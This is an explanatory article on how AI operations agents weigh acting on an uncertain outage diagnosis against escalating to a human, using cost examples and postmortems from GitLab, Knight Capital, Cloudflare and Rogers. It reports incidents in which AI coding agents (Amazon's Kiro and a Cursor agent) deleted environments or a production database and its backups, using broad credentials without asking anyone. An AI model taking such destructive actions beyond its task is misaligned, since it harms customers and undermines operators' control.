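# When an AI operations agent should act on an uncertain diagnosis and when it should call a human

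## The decision an operations agent faces during an outage

An AI operations agent is a language-model system that reads data from a running computer system, diagnoses failures in it, and can propose or carry out changes to it. Companies use these agents on production systems, the live systems that customers depend on, such as a shop's checkout, a bank's payment service, or the network inside a data center. When one of these systems fails, losses grow by the minute, and the agent usually has a likely explanation well before it can confirm it. The agent can apply a fix based on that explanation, investigate further, put the system into a safe reduced mode, or call a person. Engineers faced the same choice long before agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

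### The course of an incident

Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (SRE, the discipline of keeping large services running), defines an incident as a sequence of events and alerts that share one root cause and that engineers would discuss in the same review. When something breaks, monitoring software usually detects it and sends an alert, and somebody investigates. The next step is mitigation, an action that reduces or ends the harm to users whether or not it removes the underlying fault. Repair of the fault and a written review, called a postmortem, may follow days later. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) divides a typical incident similarly, with a short-term remediation during the response and a proposal for a long-term one only after the debrief.

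Root-cause analysis means finding the fault that started a failure, rather than the components that show symptoms. A checkout page with no fault of its own may time out because the database behind it is faulty.

The alert goes to the on-call engineer, who has agreed to be reachable for a shift, including at night. At Google, the typical response time is 5 minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. *On-Call*, a chapter in the companion workbook by Google's engineers, describes the job as diagnosing, mitigating, fixing or escalating. An engineer escalates by bringing in another person or team, while an agent does so by passing the decision to a person, along with the evidence gathered so far.

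A service that promises 99.99% availability may be down for 0.01% of the time, or about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Response times are short because one slow response can use up that whole allowance.

What the engineer has to go on is telemetry, the data that a system emits about its own behavior. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from an open-source project that standardizes such data, distinguishes three kinds:

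- Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as the error rate or the number of requests per second.
- Logs are timestamped messages from individual components.
- Traces record the path of a single request through all the services that handle it.

When a checkout is failing, a metric might show that the share of failed payments jumped at 2:02 p.m., the logs might fill with database timeouts, and a trace might show one customer's request waiting eight seconds for the database. This evidence narrows down where the problem is without establishing why it began. Telemetry can also look healthy while users are having problems. In OpenTelemetry's example, a web shop is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the cart when a customer clicks on them.

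### What agents do in late 2026

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) recounts that early AIOps systems, which applied machine learning to operational data, detected anomalies, grouped related alerts and suggested root causes, but left taking action to human operators. The agents that the paper describes act on a very large production network themselves, under a set of rules that raises or lowers their authority step by step.

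Commercial agents mostly start with the investigation. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its DevOps Agent starts work as soon as an alert fires. The agent compares metrics, logs and traces with recent deployments and code changes, then produces a root cause and a mitigation plan. A customer can then send all of this to a human support engineer with one click. AWS has since released a successor, Ops Agent, which can help to resolve issues as well as investigate them, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). ResolveAI, a start-up, sells an agent that "takes the page, closes what it can, and escalates to engineers only when needed", according to the press release in Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*. A company need not buy a dedicated product. *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your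 existing agent context* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, points out that ordinary coding agents can already investigate systems that use Kubernetes to run applications across many machines.

Google's *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, is the fullest published account of an operations agent that carries out mitigations. It describes AI Operator, which is the first to respond to production alerts, runs several investigations in parallel and selects a mitigation. The agent carries out the mitigation alone in minor incidents, but a human engineer must approve it for critical operations. The agent then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert persists. It escalates to a human if it cannot identify the cause or the case falls outside its safe operating boundaries.

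The measured benefits so far come largely from help with diagnosis. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. AWS reports that across nine teams in Amazon's advertising business, 86% of tickets received an automated root-cause analysis and mean time to resolution improved by 33%, while using additional agents to ship fixes on their own was still an experiment. Both companies were reporting on their own tools, and these figures don't measure how well an agent performs when nobody checks its diagnosis before the fix goes in.

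How many organizations allow that? Bob Laliberte, an analyst at theCUBE Research, surveyed 330 IT professionals in May 2026 about their use of AI in networking decisions. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* gives his results:

| Use of AI in networking decisions | Share |
|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1.2% |
| Recommendations only | 10% |
| Recommendations, with automation that a person triggers | 60% |
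| Autonomous actions | 28.5% |

In earlier rounds, Laliberte said, answers usually split into 20% alerts, 60% recommendations and 20% autonomous actions. So autonomy has grown by about eight or nine points, and the bigger change is that almost nobody now uses AI for alerts alone. In the most common arrangement, a person still starts the automation. When asked for the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% of respondents chose trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and get comfortable with it.

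Other surveys report higher and lower figures, partly because they asked different people different questions. In IT service management, which covers tickets and help desks, ITSM.tools' *The State of Agentic AI in ITSM 2026* reports that 15% of respondents have partly autonomous agents in limited processes and 6% have largely autonomous ones. Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment and agents to run it, found that 24% of 1,396 respondents endorse full autonomy with no human oversight. Endorsing or forecasting autonomy is much easier than adopting it. *The End of the Human in the Loop* covers a survey of 200 executives by another network vendor, Extreme Networks, in which 57% expected to take humans out of the decision loop within a year, at a time when 60% of organizations still kept them in it.

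The severity of the incident probably explains more of the spread than the sector does. The software vendor Ivanti surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries (Help Net Security, *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*). In the survey, 47% reported AI restarting services on its own and 46% reported it applying patches or fixes, but 55% would never rely on AI without human review in a high-severity incident. AI errors had reached production in the experience of 16%. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of the agent vendor Komodor, says his product solves about 30% of cases with only a notice to a human. These are routine tasks such as rollbacks (returning software or configuration to an earlier version), restarts and adding capacity.

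Organizations therefore distinguish small actions from large ones, but many are unsure where to divide them. In a survey by the monitoring company Dynatrace, 45% of respondents cited difficulty defining when agents may act alone and when they need approval.

### A worked outage

One example will serve for the calculations throughout. Its figures are fictional.

An online shop's checkout service fails, and the shop loses $1,000 a minute (the loss rate) until the service is restored. Someone changed the database configuration shortly before the failure. The agent estimates a 60% chance that this change damaged the primary database node, the main machine that stores orders, and a 40% chance that something else is wrong. The 60% is the diagnosis probability, *p*, which is the chance that a proposed fix addresses the true cause. If the agent calls the on-call engineer now, the engineer will apply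 the right fix 20 minutes later, by which time the shop will have lost $20,000.

Three fixes are open to the agent. Each would end the outage if the configuration change is the cause, and only then.

| Fix | What happens | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revert the configuration | The earlier settings come back | $2,000 |
| Fail over to the replica | A standby copy of the database takes over from the primary node | $60,000 |
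| Delete and rebuild the environment | The agent removes the servers and their data and creates them afresh | $2 million |

The last column shows the cost of a wrong action, which covers undoing the fix, any new damage, and the minutes wasted on the attempt. A wrong fix also leaves the original outage running, so the $20,000 cost of waiting for the engineer is added to this amount.

The example is simpler than a real outage. It leaves out the time a correct fix takes to run, and its engineer always arrives on schedule and is always right.

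### Four options, each with a price per minute

Acting on the 60% diagnosis could end the outage at once and save the whole $20,000, but the potential saving shrinks as time passes. If the agent calls the engineer at the start and has still not acted 15 minutes later, a correct fix saves only the last five minutes, or $5,000, while a wrong failover still costs $60,000. By then, acting may not be worth the risk, even if it was at the start.

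**Investigating** costs $1,000 for each minute of further checks, unless the engineer is already on the way and the minutes would pass anyway. At Google, a separate set of agents gathers context for an alert before it reaches a person, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues give those agents about two minutes because any delay in mitigation is costly. In the worked outage, two minutes cost $2,000, the same as trying the configuration revert and being wrong, so a longer check is worthwhile only if it could rule out a mistake worse than that.

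**Holding** means putting the system into a degraded but stable mode that limits losses while the cause is still unknown. For instance, the shop might accept orders and charge the cards later. Holding rarely stops the losses entirely, but every dollar per minute it cuts from the loss rate saves $20 over the 20 minutes spent waiting for the engineer. The mode takes some effort to enter and leave, and the backlog of uncharged orders grows the longer it lasts.

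**Escalating** costs $20,000 here, and the length of the wait matters more than the responder's skill. A 20-minute outage would also by itself exceed the 13 minutes of downtime a quarter that a 99.99% uptime promise allows. Escalation can still be by far the cheapest choice when the only available fix could do $2 million of harm.

An agent can combine these options by calling the engineer, putting the checkout into a holding state and continuing to investigate while the engineer gets to a laptop. When AI Operator escalates, it posts its full investigation history so the engineer doesn't have to start from scratch. If the agent does nothing until it is certain of the cause, the outage continues to cost $1,000 a minute.

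### Three uncertainties inside one confidence figure

Suppose the agent reports that it is "60% confident" in reverting the configuration. This could mean any of three things, and evidence about one may be useless for assessing the others.

It could mean that the cause is right. This is *p*, which language models are particularly weak at judging. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on his incident work as a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic. He rates models as superhuman at observing logs and traces but finds that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation. A configuration change shortly before an outage invites this mistake, because it may have broken the database or may be one of many changes that happened to go out that afternoon.

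It could also mean that the fix would work if the cause is right. A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee this. If a bad setting has already corrupted files on the database node, restoring the old setting stops further corruption but leaves the node broken. A correct diagnosis can also come with a remedy too vague to use. When Google evaluates its agents, a mitigation counts as correct only if it matches the exact parameters of the verified answer, such as the specific program and version, so a general suggestion to roll back does not pass. If there is a 60% chance that the cause is right, and an 80% chance that the fix works when it is, the chance of both is 48%. The worked outage assumes that the fix is certain to work if the cause is right, so the chance of success is also 60%. A fix can also work without a correct diagnosis, as when a restart clears a fault that nobody ever identified.

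The harm a fix would do if the diagnosis is wrong is a separate unknown, and it can change while the diagnosis stays the same. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking one block of servers out of the pool that receives traffic. The risk is normally low, but it is high during a regional peak because the remaining servers may lack the capacity to take over the load. Checking spare capacity would reveal this, but searching the logs further for the cause of the outage would not. A dry run, which predicts a command's outcome without changing anything, might also reveal it. Google requires a dry-run mode in every tool that its agents use on production.

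The confidence required before the agent acts has to depend on the fix. In the checkout outage, *p* is 60% for all three fixes, but the cost of being wrong is 1,000 times as high for the rebuild as for the revert. A single threshold of 50% would let the agent delete the environment, while one of 90% would stop it from even restoring yesterday's settings, and the company would pay $20,000 to have an engineer do it. A short formula can set the threshold for each fix from the costs.

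## What wrong fixes and slow diagnoses have cost in real outages

A company deciding how confident a real agent must be before it acts has to estimate how much harm wrong fixes and slow diagnoses would do to the company. Published reviews of past outages are the natural place to start. The most detailed ones describe failures that human engineers handled. Agents have been carrying out fixes for only a short time, and accounts of their mistakes are less detailed.

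### Dividing the loss between fault and response

The total cost of an outage mixes two things: the harm that the fault would have done anyway and the harm that the response added. One way to separate them is to compare what happened with what a competent response would have achieved:

total loss = (loss rate × minutes a competent response needs) + (loss rate × extra minutes) + new damage

The first term comes from the fault and the other two from the response. In the example outage, the engineer needs 20 minutes, so the fault costs $20,000. If the engineer first follows a wrong theory for 15 minutes, the outage lasts 35 minutes and costs $35,000, including $15,000 from the response. A mistaken failover brings the total to $80,000, including $60,000 from the response.

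The comparison is with a competent response rather than a perfect one, because people on call don't know the cause from the start. Someone who did could have ended the outage in a minute.

The method is weak because someone has to estimate how long the competent response would have taken, since it never happened. Timestamps help because a wrong theory can't have added more minutes than the whole diagnosis took. Without them, the division of time is often guesswork.

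### Deleting the wrong database at GitLab

On the evening of January 31, 2017, heavy load on GitLab.com, a site where programmers store and discuss their code, prevented many users from posting comments. The load also broke replication, the process that copies each change from the primary database to a standby. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what happened next in unusual detail.

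To restart replication, the engineers had to empty the standby's data directory and copy the whole database across again. One of them emptied it, but the copying tool then hung with no explanation. At about 11:30 p.m. UTC, an engineer wondered whether the earlier attempts had left stray files in the directory. That guess was wrong. The tool normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data, as a colleague who wasn't there that night later explained. To be safe, the engineer decided to delete the directory again, but ran the command on the primary database, believing it was the standby.

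The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command. By then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to notes GitLab published at the time.

The engineer held two false beliefs, and one was far more harmful than the other. If the command had run on the standby, which held nothing of value by then, being wrong about the stray files would have wasted only a few minutes, so a vague hunch was reason enough to delete them there. The deletion did harm because the engineer was wrong about which machine it would run on. The probability that a diagnosis is correct doesn't account for that kind of error, because an agent can be 95% sure of the cause and still run the command on the wrong server.

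The engineers then found that the deletion would be hard to undo. The storage for the nightly backups was empty because the backup program was too old for the database and had been failing. The mail system had rejected the emails warning of the failures. The standby was empty too, and nobody had switched on disk snapshots for the database servers. The best remaining copy was one an engineer had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data.

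Copying that snapshot back over slow disks took around 18 hours, and the site was down for about as long. GitLab estimated that it permanently lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

Before the deletion, the site was slow but running. The load problem might have kept it slow for some hours more, but the response to that problem caused essentially all of the downtime and all of the data loss.

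### Removing good code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading on August 1, 2012. The main public record is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement with the firm, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight had written new code for its order router, the system that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. A technician installed the code on only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker) that had once switched Power Peg on. When flagged orders arrived at the market opening, seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Because of a change made in 2005, Power Peg could no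 longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The new code had kept those servers working. Removing it left Power Peg in place there as well, and further customer orders set it off, so the defect that had been running on one server could now run on all eight. The SEC's order does not record the staff's reasoning, but they may have blamed the new code because the trading program it served had started that morning.

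The faulty orders kept coming, and Knight's unwanted positions reached about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. Senior staff had watched a large position build up from the opening, but their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits Knight had set, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The SEC doesn't give the time of the removal or the trading volume before and after it, so we can't tell how much of the $460 million loss the removal added. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but the rate may have been well below that before the removal and above it afterwards.

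Knight had two clearer chances to limit its losses. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened, when the fix would have cost almost nothing. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning router from the market. Staff could have done this without knowing the cause, and each minute saved would have avoided around $10 million in losses on average.

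The Knight case matters for operations agents because rollback is among the first fixes that companies let them apply alone. Rollback depends on the assumption that the earlier version still works in the present system, which was false at Knight. The worked outage's estimate of only $2,000 for a mistaken configuration revert depends on the same assumption.

### Suspecting an attack at Cloudflare

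In both of those cases, a wrong action did new damage. On November 18, 2025, a wrong diagnosis instead delayed engineers at Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. Visitors to sites across the network were getting error pages, and the engineers first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic.

Cloudflare (2025) later explained that the actual cause of the outage was a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change made a routine query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that the query produced for Cloudflare's bot detection. The software that routes traffic could accept at most 200 entries from this file, and it crashed when it loaded more.

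The attack theory was reasonable at first:

- The network kept recovering and failing again, which is very unusual for an internal fault. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and only the updated parts of the database produced a bad one, so good and bad files went out in turn.
- Cloudflare's status page went down at about the same time, although it runs on entirely separate infrastructure. This was a coincidence.
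- There had been a recent series of large attacks, and engineers in the incident chat worried that this was the next.

Eventually every part of the database was producing bad files and the errors became constant, which removed the strangest piece of evidence for an attack. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from outside, saw responses that indicated a failure inside the servers rather than a connection problem. That was evidence against a simple flood of traffic, but it was not conclusive, because a server under attack can also return errors.

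Cloudflare's timeline allows a better division than Knight's:

| Time (UTC) | Minutes | What the engineers were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 11:28–13:05 | 97 | Investigating, and trying to help one failing service by adjusting traffic and limiting accounts |
| 13:05–13:37 | 32 | Still investigating, after a bypass had reduced the harm to two products |
| 13:37–14:30 | 53 | Preparing, testing and sending out an earlier version of the file |
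| 14:30–17:06 | 156 | Restarting the remaining services while most were already working |

The main outage lasted 182 minutes, and for the first 129 the engineers had not settled on the cause. They therefore lost at most 129 minutes to the attack theory. The true figure is probably much lower, because any team would have needed some of that time and the engineers were also distracted by a symptom, the slow responses of a storage service that other products depend on. Cloudflare does not say when it gave up the attack theory. It reports no damage from the measures that failed, so the response did no harm beyond the lost time.

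The table also shows that knowing the cause does not end an outage. The main fix came 53 minutes after the engineers became confident in their diagnosis. The bypass at 13:05, however, helped customers half an hour before anyone was sure what was wrong.

Less than three weeks later, on December 5, Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes. Its engineers triggered this one with a configuration change meant to protect against a newly discovered software vulnerability. The network had been working before the change, so the entire outage was caused by the response to the vulnerability.

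### Fourteen hours without a cause at Rogers

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, took far longer to find the fault behind its outage of July 8, 2022. More than 12 million customers lost mobile and internet service, and many could not reach emergency services by phone. The Canadian regulator commissioned an independent review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

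At 4:43 a.m., during an upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass traffic between customers and the core of the network. The filter had limited how much routing information reached the core routers. Without it, the core routers received more than their memory could hold, and by 4:58 they had stopped carrying traffic.

The engineers focused on the core routers, where the failure was visible. They also suspected two changes from that night's maintenance and had trouble deciding which to reverse. Early in the morning, the chief technology officer warned his counterparts at two other operators about possible cyberattacks. The engineers took about 14 hours to determine that the distribution routers were flooding the core.

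Poor reasoning explains only part of this delay. The outage also cut engineers off from most of what they needed to diagnose it. They could not read the error logs of the failed routers, and the separate network for managing equipment depended on the same core, so they had to travel to the sites. Staff took more than two hours to reach the operations center. Their own phones ran on Rogers, and it took close to five hours to send out SIM cards from other carriers.

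The first large group of customers was back online at 8:32 p.m., within two hours of the diagnosis, and the outage ended at about 7:00 the next morning, some 26 hours after it began. Finding the cause took slightly over half of that time. Even with a much quicker diagnosis, careful restoration would still have taken hours, because millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again.

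Not all of the 14 hours can be attributed to mistaken theories, and the public record does not show how many can. A staff letter from the regulator, CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), explains that Rogers had designated parts of the review confidential. The published timeline omits many entries, including those around the time of diagnosis. The review also gives no total cost in dollars.

An automated risk rating also contributed to the failure. Rogers's risk algorithm rated the upgrade as high risk at first, then lowered the rating as each phase succeeded. It rated the sixth phase, which included deleting the filter, as low risk, so staff did not have to test it in a laboratory. But the earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was little evidence that this one was safe. An operations agent that grows more confident after a run of successful fixes could make the same error. It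 could also be cut off, as the engineers were, if its telemetry and its means of calling a human run over the network that has failed.

### Deletions by AI agents

The best-known incident involving an agent took place at AWS in December 2025. Four people familiar with it told the Financial Times, whose account The Decoder summarizes, that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The incident interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee, quoted in OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

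Amazon disputes much of this. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it classes as user error, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to analyze their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

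These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent deletes something only if its permissions allow it and it decides to. Amazon addressed the permissions in its reply but neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. It called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which limits the harm from both excessive permissions and an agent's bad decisions.

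Neither side has said what Kiro was trying to repair or what cause it had diagnosed, so we can't tell whether it misdiagnosed a fault or diagnosed it correctly and chose a drastic remedy. The original problem was probably minor, in which case nearly all of the 13 hours came from the response, but this is a guess. It is clearer that the harm from deleting an environment depends on what the environment does. In the worked example of an outage, a mistaken rebuild costs $2 million, whereas apparently almost no one noticed the loss of a cost-analysis page in one region.

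A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was much worse for customers. In spring 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database along with the backups, which were stored in the same place. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

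Railway, the cloud provider that held the data, has confirmed the main facts. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on a developer's machine, and that the token worked for the entire account. Abdelwahab adds on the company's blog that deletions through Railway's API took effect immediately, while deletions through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to API deletions.

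What the agent believed is much less certain. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports the founder's account that the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and deleted the storage volume to solve the problem. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), the founder presents the agent's written explanation as a confession. But a language model writes such an explanation after the event, and it is not a record of what led to the command. The agent may have misjudged the cause or what the volume contained, as the engineer at GitLab misjudged which machine he was on.

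This loss is unusually easy to divide between the original fault and the agent's response. The credential problem was in a test environment and was not hurting any customers. If the agent had stopped and asked someone, it would have taken a few minutes of a developer's time, so practically the entire 30 hours was due to the agent's response.

### What published reviews leave out

These incidents are a poor guide to how often a wrong fix does serious harm, because they became public due to their size. A regulator investigated Knight, another commissioned the Rogers review, and GitLab and Cloudflare owed their customers an explanation. A mistaken restart that wastes two minutes is rarely reported publicly.

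Suppose an agent reverts the configuration in 100 outages like the one at the online shop, and its diagnosis is right 60% of the time. The 60 correct reverts save $20,000 each, or $1.2 million in total, and the 40 wrong ones waste $2,000 each, or $80,000. Probably none of the 100 would lead to a published review. If the agent also deleted a database once that year, only the deletion would be on the public record, and a reader might conclude that agents should never act alone.

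The selection of outages for review also makes waiting look worse. A slow diagnosis makes an outage long, and long outages are the ones that get reviewed. Reviews therefore over-represent both disastrous actions and disastrous delays, so we can't tell which mistake is more common by counting cases. We also can't tell whether agents make more mistakes than people, because we would need to know how many fixes each attempted.

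Smaller failures are sometimes reported in places where nobody checks the reports. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, the user johanstivenrengifo reported asking an agent to analyze a connection error and finding that it had deleted the database and its disk. The post includes no timeline or confirmation from the company, though it may well be accurate.

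Accounts of even the large incidents are incomplete, and they often come from organizations with an interest in how they read. Knight settled without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a single week, and Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, linked the trouble to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

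Reviewers also know the cause of the outage when they write. The 97 e-mails at Knight that morning were automated messages of a kind that staff generally did not read, but they look like an obvious warning to anyone who has heard of Power Peg. With hindsight, reviewers overestimate how quickly a competent team would have responded, and so they attribute too much of the loss to the responders.

Published incidents can still show how much harm wrong fixes and slow diagnoses can do, and which assumptions turn out to be false, such as the assumption that backups exist or that the previous version is safe. An organization needs its own records to know how often these problems happen, and the records have to include wrong fixes that did no harm. Some companies have the beginnings of such records. Amazon, for example, says it reviews incidents internally whether or not they affected customers.

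## Whether to restore service first or find the cause first

Cloudflare's engineers reduced the harm to customers before they were sure of the cause. Many engineers would recommend restoring service first and looking for the cause afterwards in nearly every outage. The argument for diagnosing first is that acting before understanding a failure may destroy evidence, hide a fault that later returns, or make the outage worse.

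### Why Google tells engineers to restore service first

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its first book on site reliability engineering, tells engineers facing a major outage to first make the system work as well as it can, for example by sending traffic to servers that still work. Their first response may be to look for the root cause, but the chapter tells them to "ignore that instinct". It compares this to aviation, where novice pilots learn to fly the plane first and troubleshoot second. Google's *Incident Response*, from the companion workbook, lists the steps for an active incident in order: assess the impact, mitigate it, analyze the root cause, and afterwards fix the cause and write a postmortem.

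The reasoning is that users suffer until somebody mitigates the outage, and understanding a new failure takes a long time. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, argues that it is far easier to build mitigations that work for many kinds of outage than to speed up diagnosis. She calls these generic mitigations, and their most important characteristic is that an engineer can use them without fully understanding the outage. The common ones are:

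- **Rollback** of software, configuration or data.
- **Traffic drain**, which moves requests away from a failing server or region.
- **Added capacity**, which brings in more servers to share the load.
- **Feature switch-off**, which disables part of a service so that the rest keeps running.

Google's workbook describes an outage in which a generic mitigation would have saved about two hours. Customers in Europe could not create clusters (groups of machines that run their applications) on Google's Kubernetes service. At 9:56 a.m. the responders traced the failure to a corrupt image, a packaged copy of a program. They then worked on specific repairs, including a roughly hour-long rebuild that they had to restart when it was 90% done. The outage ended at 12:11 p.m. Google concluded that returning all images to a known good state would have ended it by 10 a.m., but the team had no tool to do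 that.

At 9:56 the responders were also partly wrong, because they blamed Docker Hub, a public library of images, when the corrupt copy was in Google's own storage. Rolling back the images would still have worked, but one of their specific repairs was to ask Docker to fix an image that was not the problem.

### How much diagnosis each mitigation needs

Generic mitigations still require some diagnosis. In Mace's example, an engineer drains one server because a new release is causing errors on it. Half an hour later, the next server receives the release and fails the same way.

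The least sufficient diagnosis for a mitigation is the weakest claim about the failure that, if true, means the mitigation will stop the harm. It usually covers several possible causes. If only one of them can be the true cause, the diagnosis probability for the mitigation is the sum of their probabilities:

*p* for a mitigation = sum of the probabilities of all the causes it would deal with

Suppose a service fails after a release containing ten changes, and the agent gives each change a 9% chance of being the cause. If it tries to repair one, it has a 9% chance of choosing the right one. A rollback removes all ten, so it has a 90% chance of removing the cause.

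The table gives the least sufficient diagnosis for three mitigations, along with what has to be true for the action to be safe.

| Mitigation | What has to be true | A quick check | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The fault came with a recent change, and the earlier version still works with current data | Did errors start after the change, and only on servers that received it? | Which line of code or setting is wrong |
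| Traffic drain | The fault affects one place, and the others can carry its traffic | Are error rates normal elsewhere, and is there spare capacity? | Why that place is failing |
| Restart | The fault is in something the program built up while running, such as memory it failed to release, and a restart will not lose data | Did the program work normally after its last restart? | What caused the build-up |

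Rolling back a recent change is often a good first guess. In the essay *Incidents*, an engineer reviewed just over 100 critical incidents and found that a change had preceded more than two-thirds of them. But a company that releases software dozens of times a day will find a recent change before almost any incident, so timing alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if servers that haven't received the change are still working. Timing can also rule out a release quickly. In the Kubernetes outage, a senior engineer compared the timing of the day's release with that of the alerts and concluded that it wasn't responsible.

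An agent may be good at restoring service and poor at explaining failures, or the reverse. SREGym, a benchmark for operations agents, scores the two abilities separately.

### What can go wrong, and what to do about it

A restart clears a program's memory, which may hold the only record of what the program was doing when it failed. If the fault returns a week later, the engineers have to investigate it without that record.

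The agent can usually save evidence before it restores service. Google advises engineers to restore service quickly but reminds them that they can still preserve logs and other evidence. Before a restart, an agent can copy the logs and save a snapshot of the program's memory. If several servers have the same fault, it can stop sending traffic to one, leave it running for engineers to study, and restart the rest.

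But saving evidence takes time. In the online shop example, spending 30 seconds copying logs costs $500, which is probably worthwhile. A ten-minute memory snapshot costs $10,000, half as much as waiting for the engineer. A team can avoid most of this cost by continuously sending logs to a separate machine.

The agent's own actions can also make the evidence harder to interpret. Google warns, for instance, that turning on detailed logging may make a slow system slower, so that engineers can't tell whether the original problem is getting worse. The agent should record each change it makes and when.

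In May 2017, a developer noticed that a new version of the Google Home smart speaker's software was requesting voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users. A colleague attributed the extra traffic to a known bug, which later turned out to explain only part of it. The team got the server's limit on requests temporarily raised and resumed the release, but the fault returned.

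On May 31, users began to report errors. The team raised the quota again, the errors stopped, and the release continued. The release reached all users on Saturday, June 3, and they lost half of their requests that weekend. A third quota increase ended the outage on Sunday, and the team found the root cause soon after.

Each increase stopped the harm for a time. Google judged that after the first increase, the team should have postponed the release until it fully understood the cause. An agent that restores service should likewise block the suspect change until someone has explained the failure.

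Even a failed mitigation can help engineers find the cause. On the Sunday, engineers drained one group of servers and the errors moved to others, which was further evidence that the quota was the problem.

An overload can sustain itself. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 850 arrive. An agent drains two servers that seem slow. The other eight can handle only 800, so 50 requests fail each second, and customers' apps send them again, so 900 requests arrive in the next second and 950 in the one after. The servers also waste time on requests that customers have already abandoned, so they complete less useful work as the load rises. Putting the two servers back may not end the overload, and restarting the other eight could make it worse because they would be unavailable while they started up.

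The remedy is to reduce the load first, by rejecting some or all requests and then gradually letting them back in. Google recommends dropping traffic in bulk where necessary to prevent a cascading failure, in which one overloaded part brings down the next. This is also a generic mitigation, because the agent needs to know that the servers are overloaded but not why.

Mace warns that far too many teams think their rollbacks are safe and learn otherwise during an outage, as Knight Capital did. The risk may be growing as AI tools write more code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove security patches and bug fixes. They recommend switching off only the faulty feature instead. That requires a more precise diagnosis than a rollback does, because the agent has to know which feature is at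 fault.

An article on DZone, a site for software developers, argues that it is better to be slow and safe than to rush and break things when changing production during an incident. Its main recommendation is to spend only another 30 seconds verifying a change before making it. That delay would cost the shop $500. A similar check at GitLab might have shown that the engineer was about to delete the wrong database.

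### How Microsoft's engineers restored service

The most relevant data on what engineers do come from Microsoft. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studies 152 high-severity incidents in Microsoft Teams, and Satarin (2023) presents its figures in a talk with the same title. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses similar categories for serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services.

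| What restored service | Microsoft Teams | Generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
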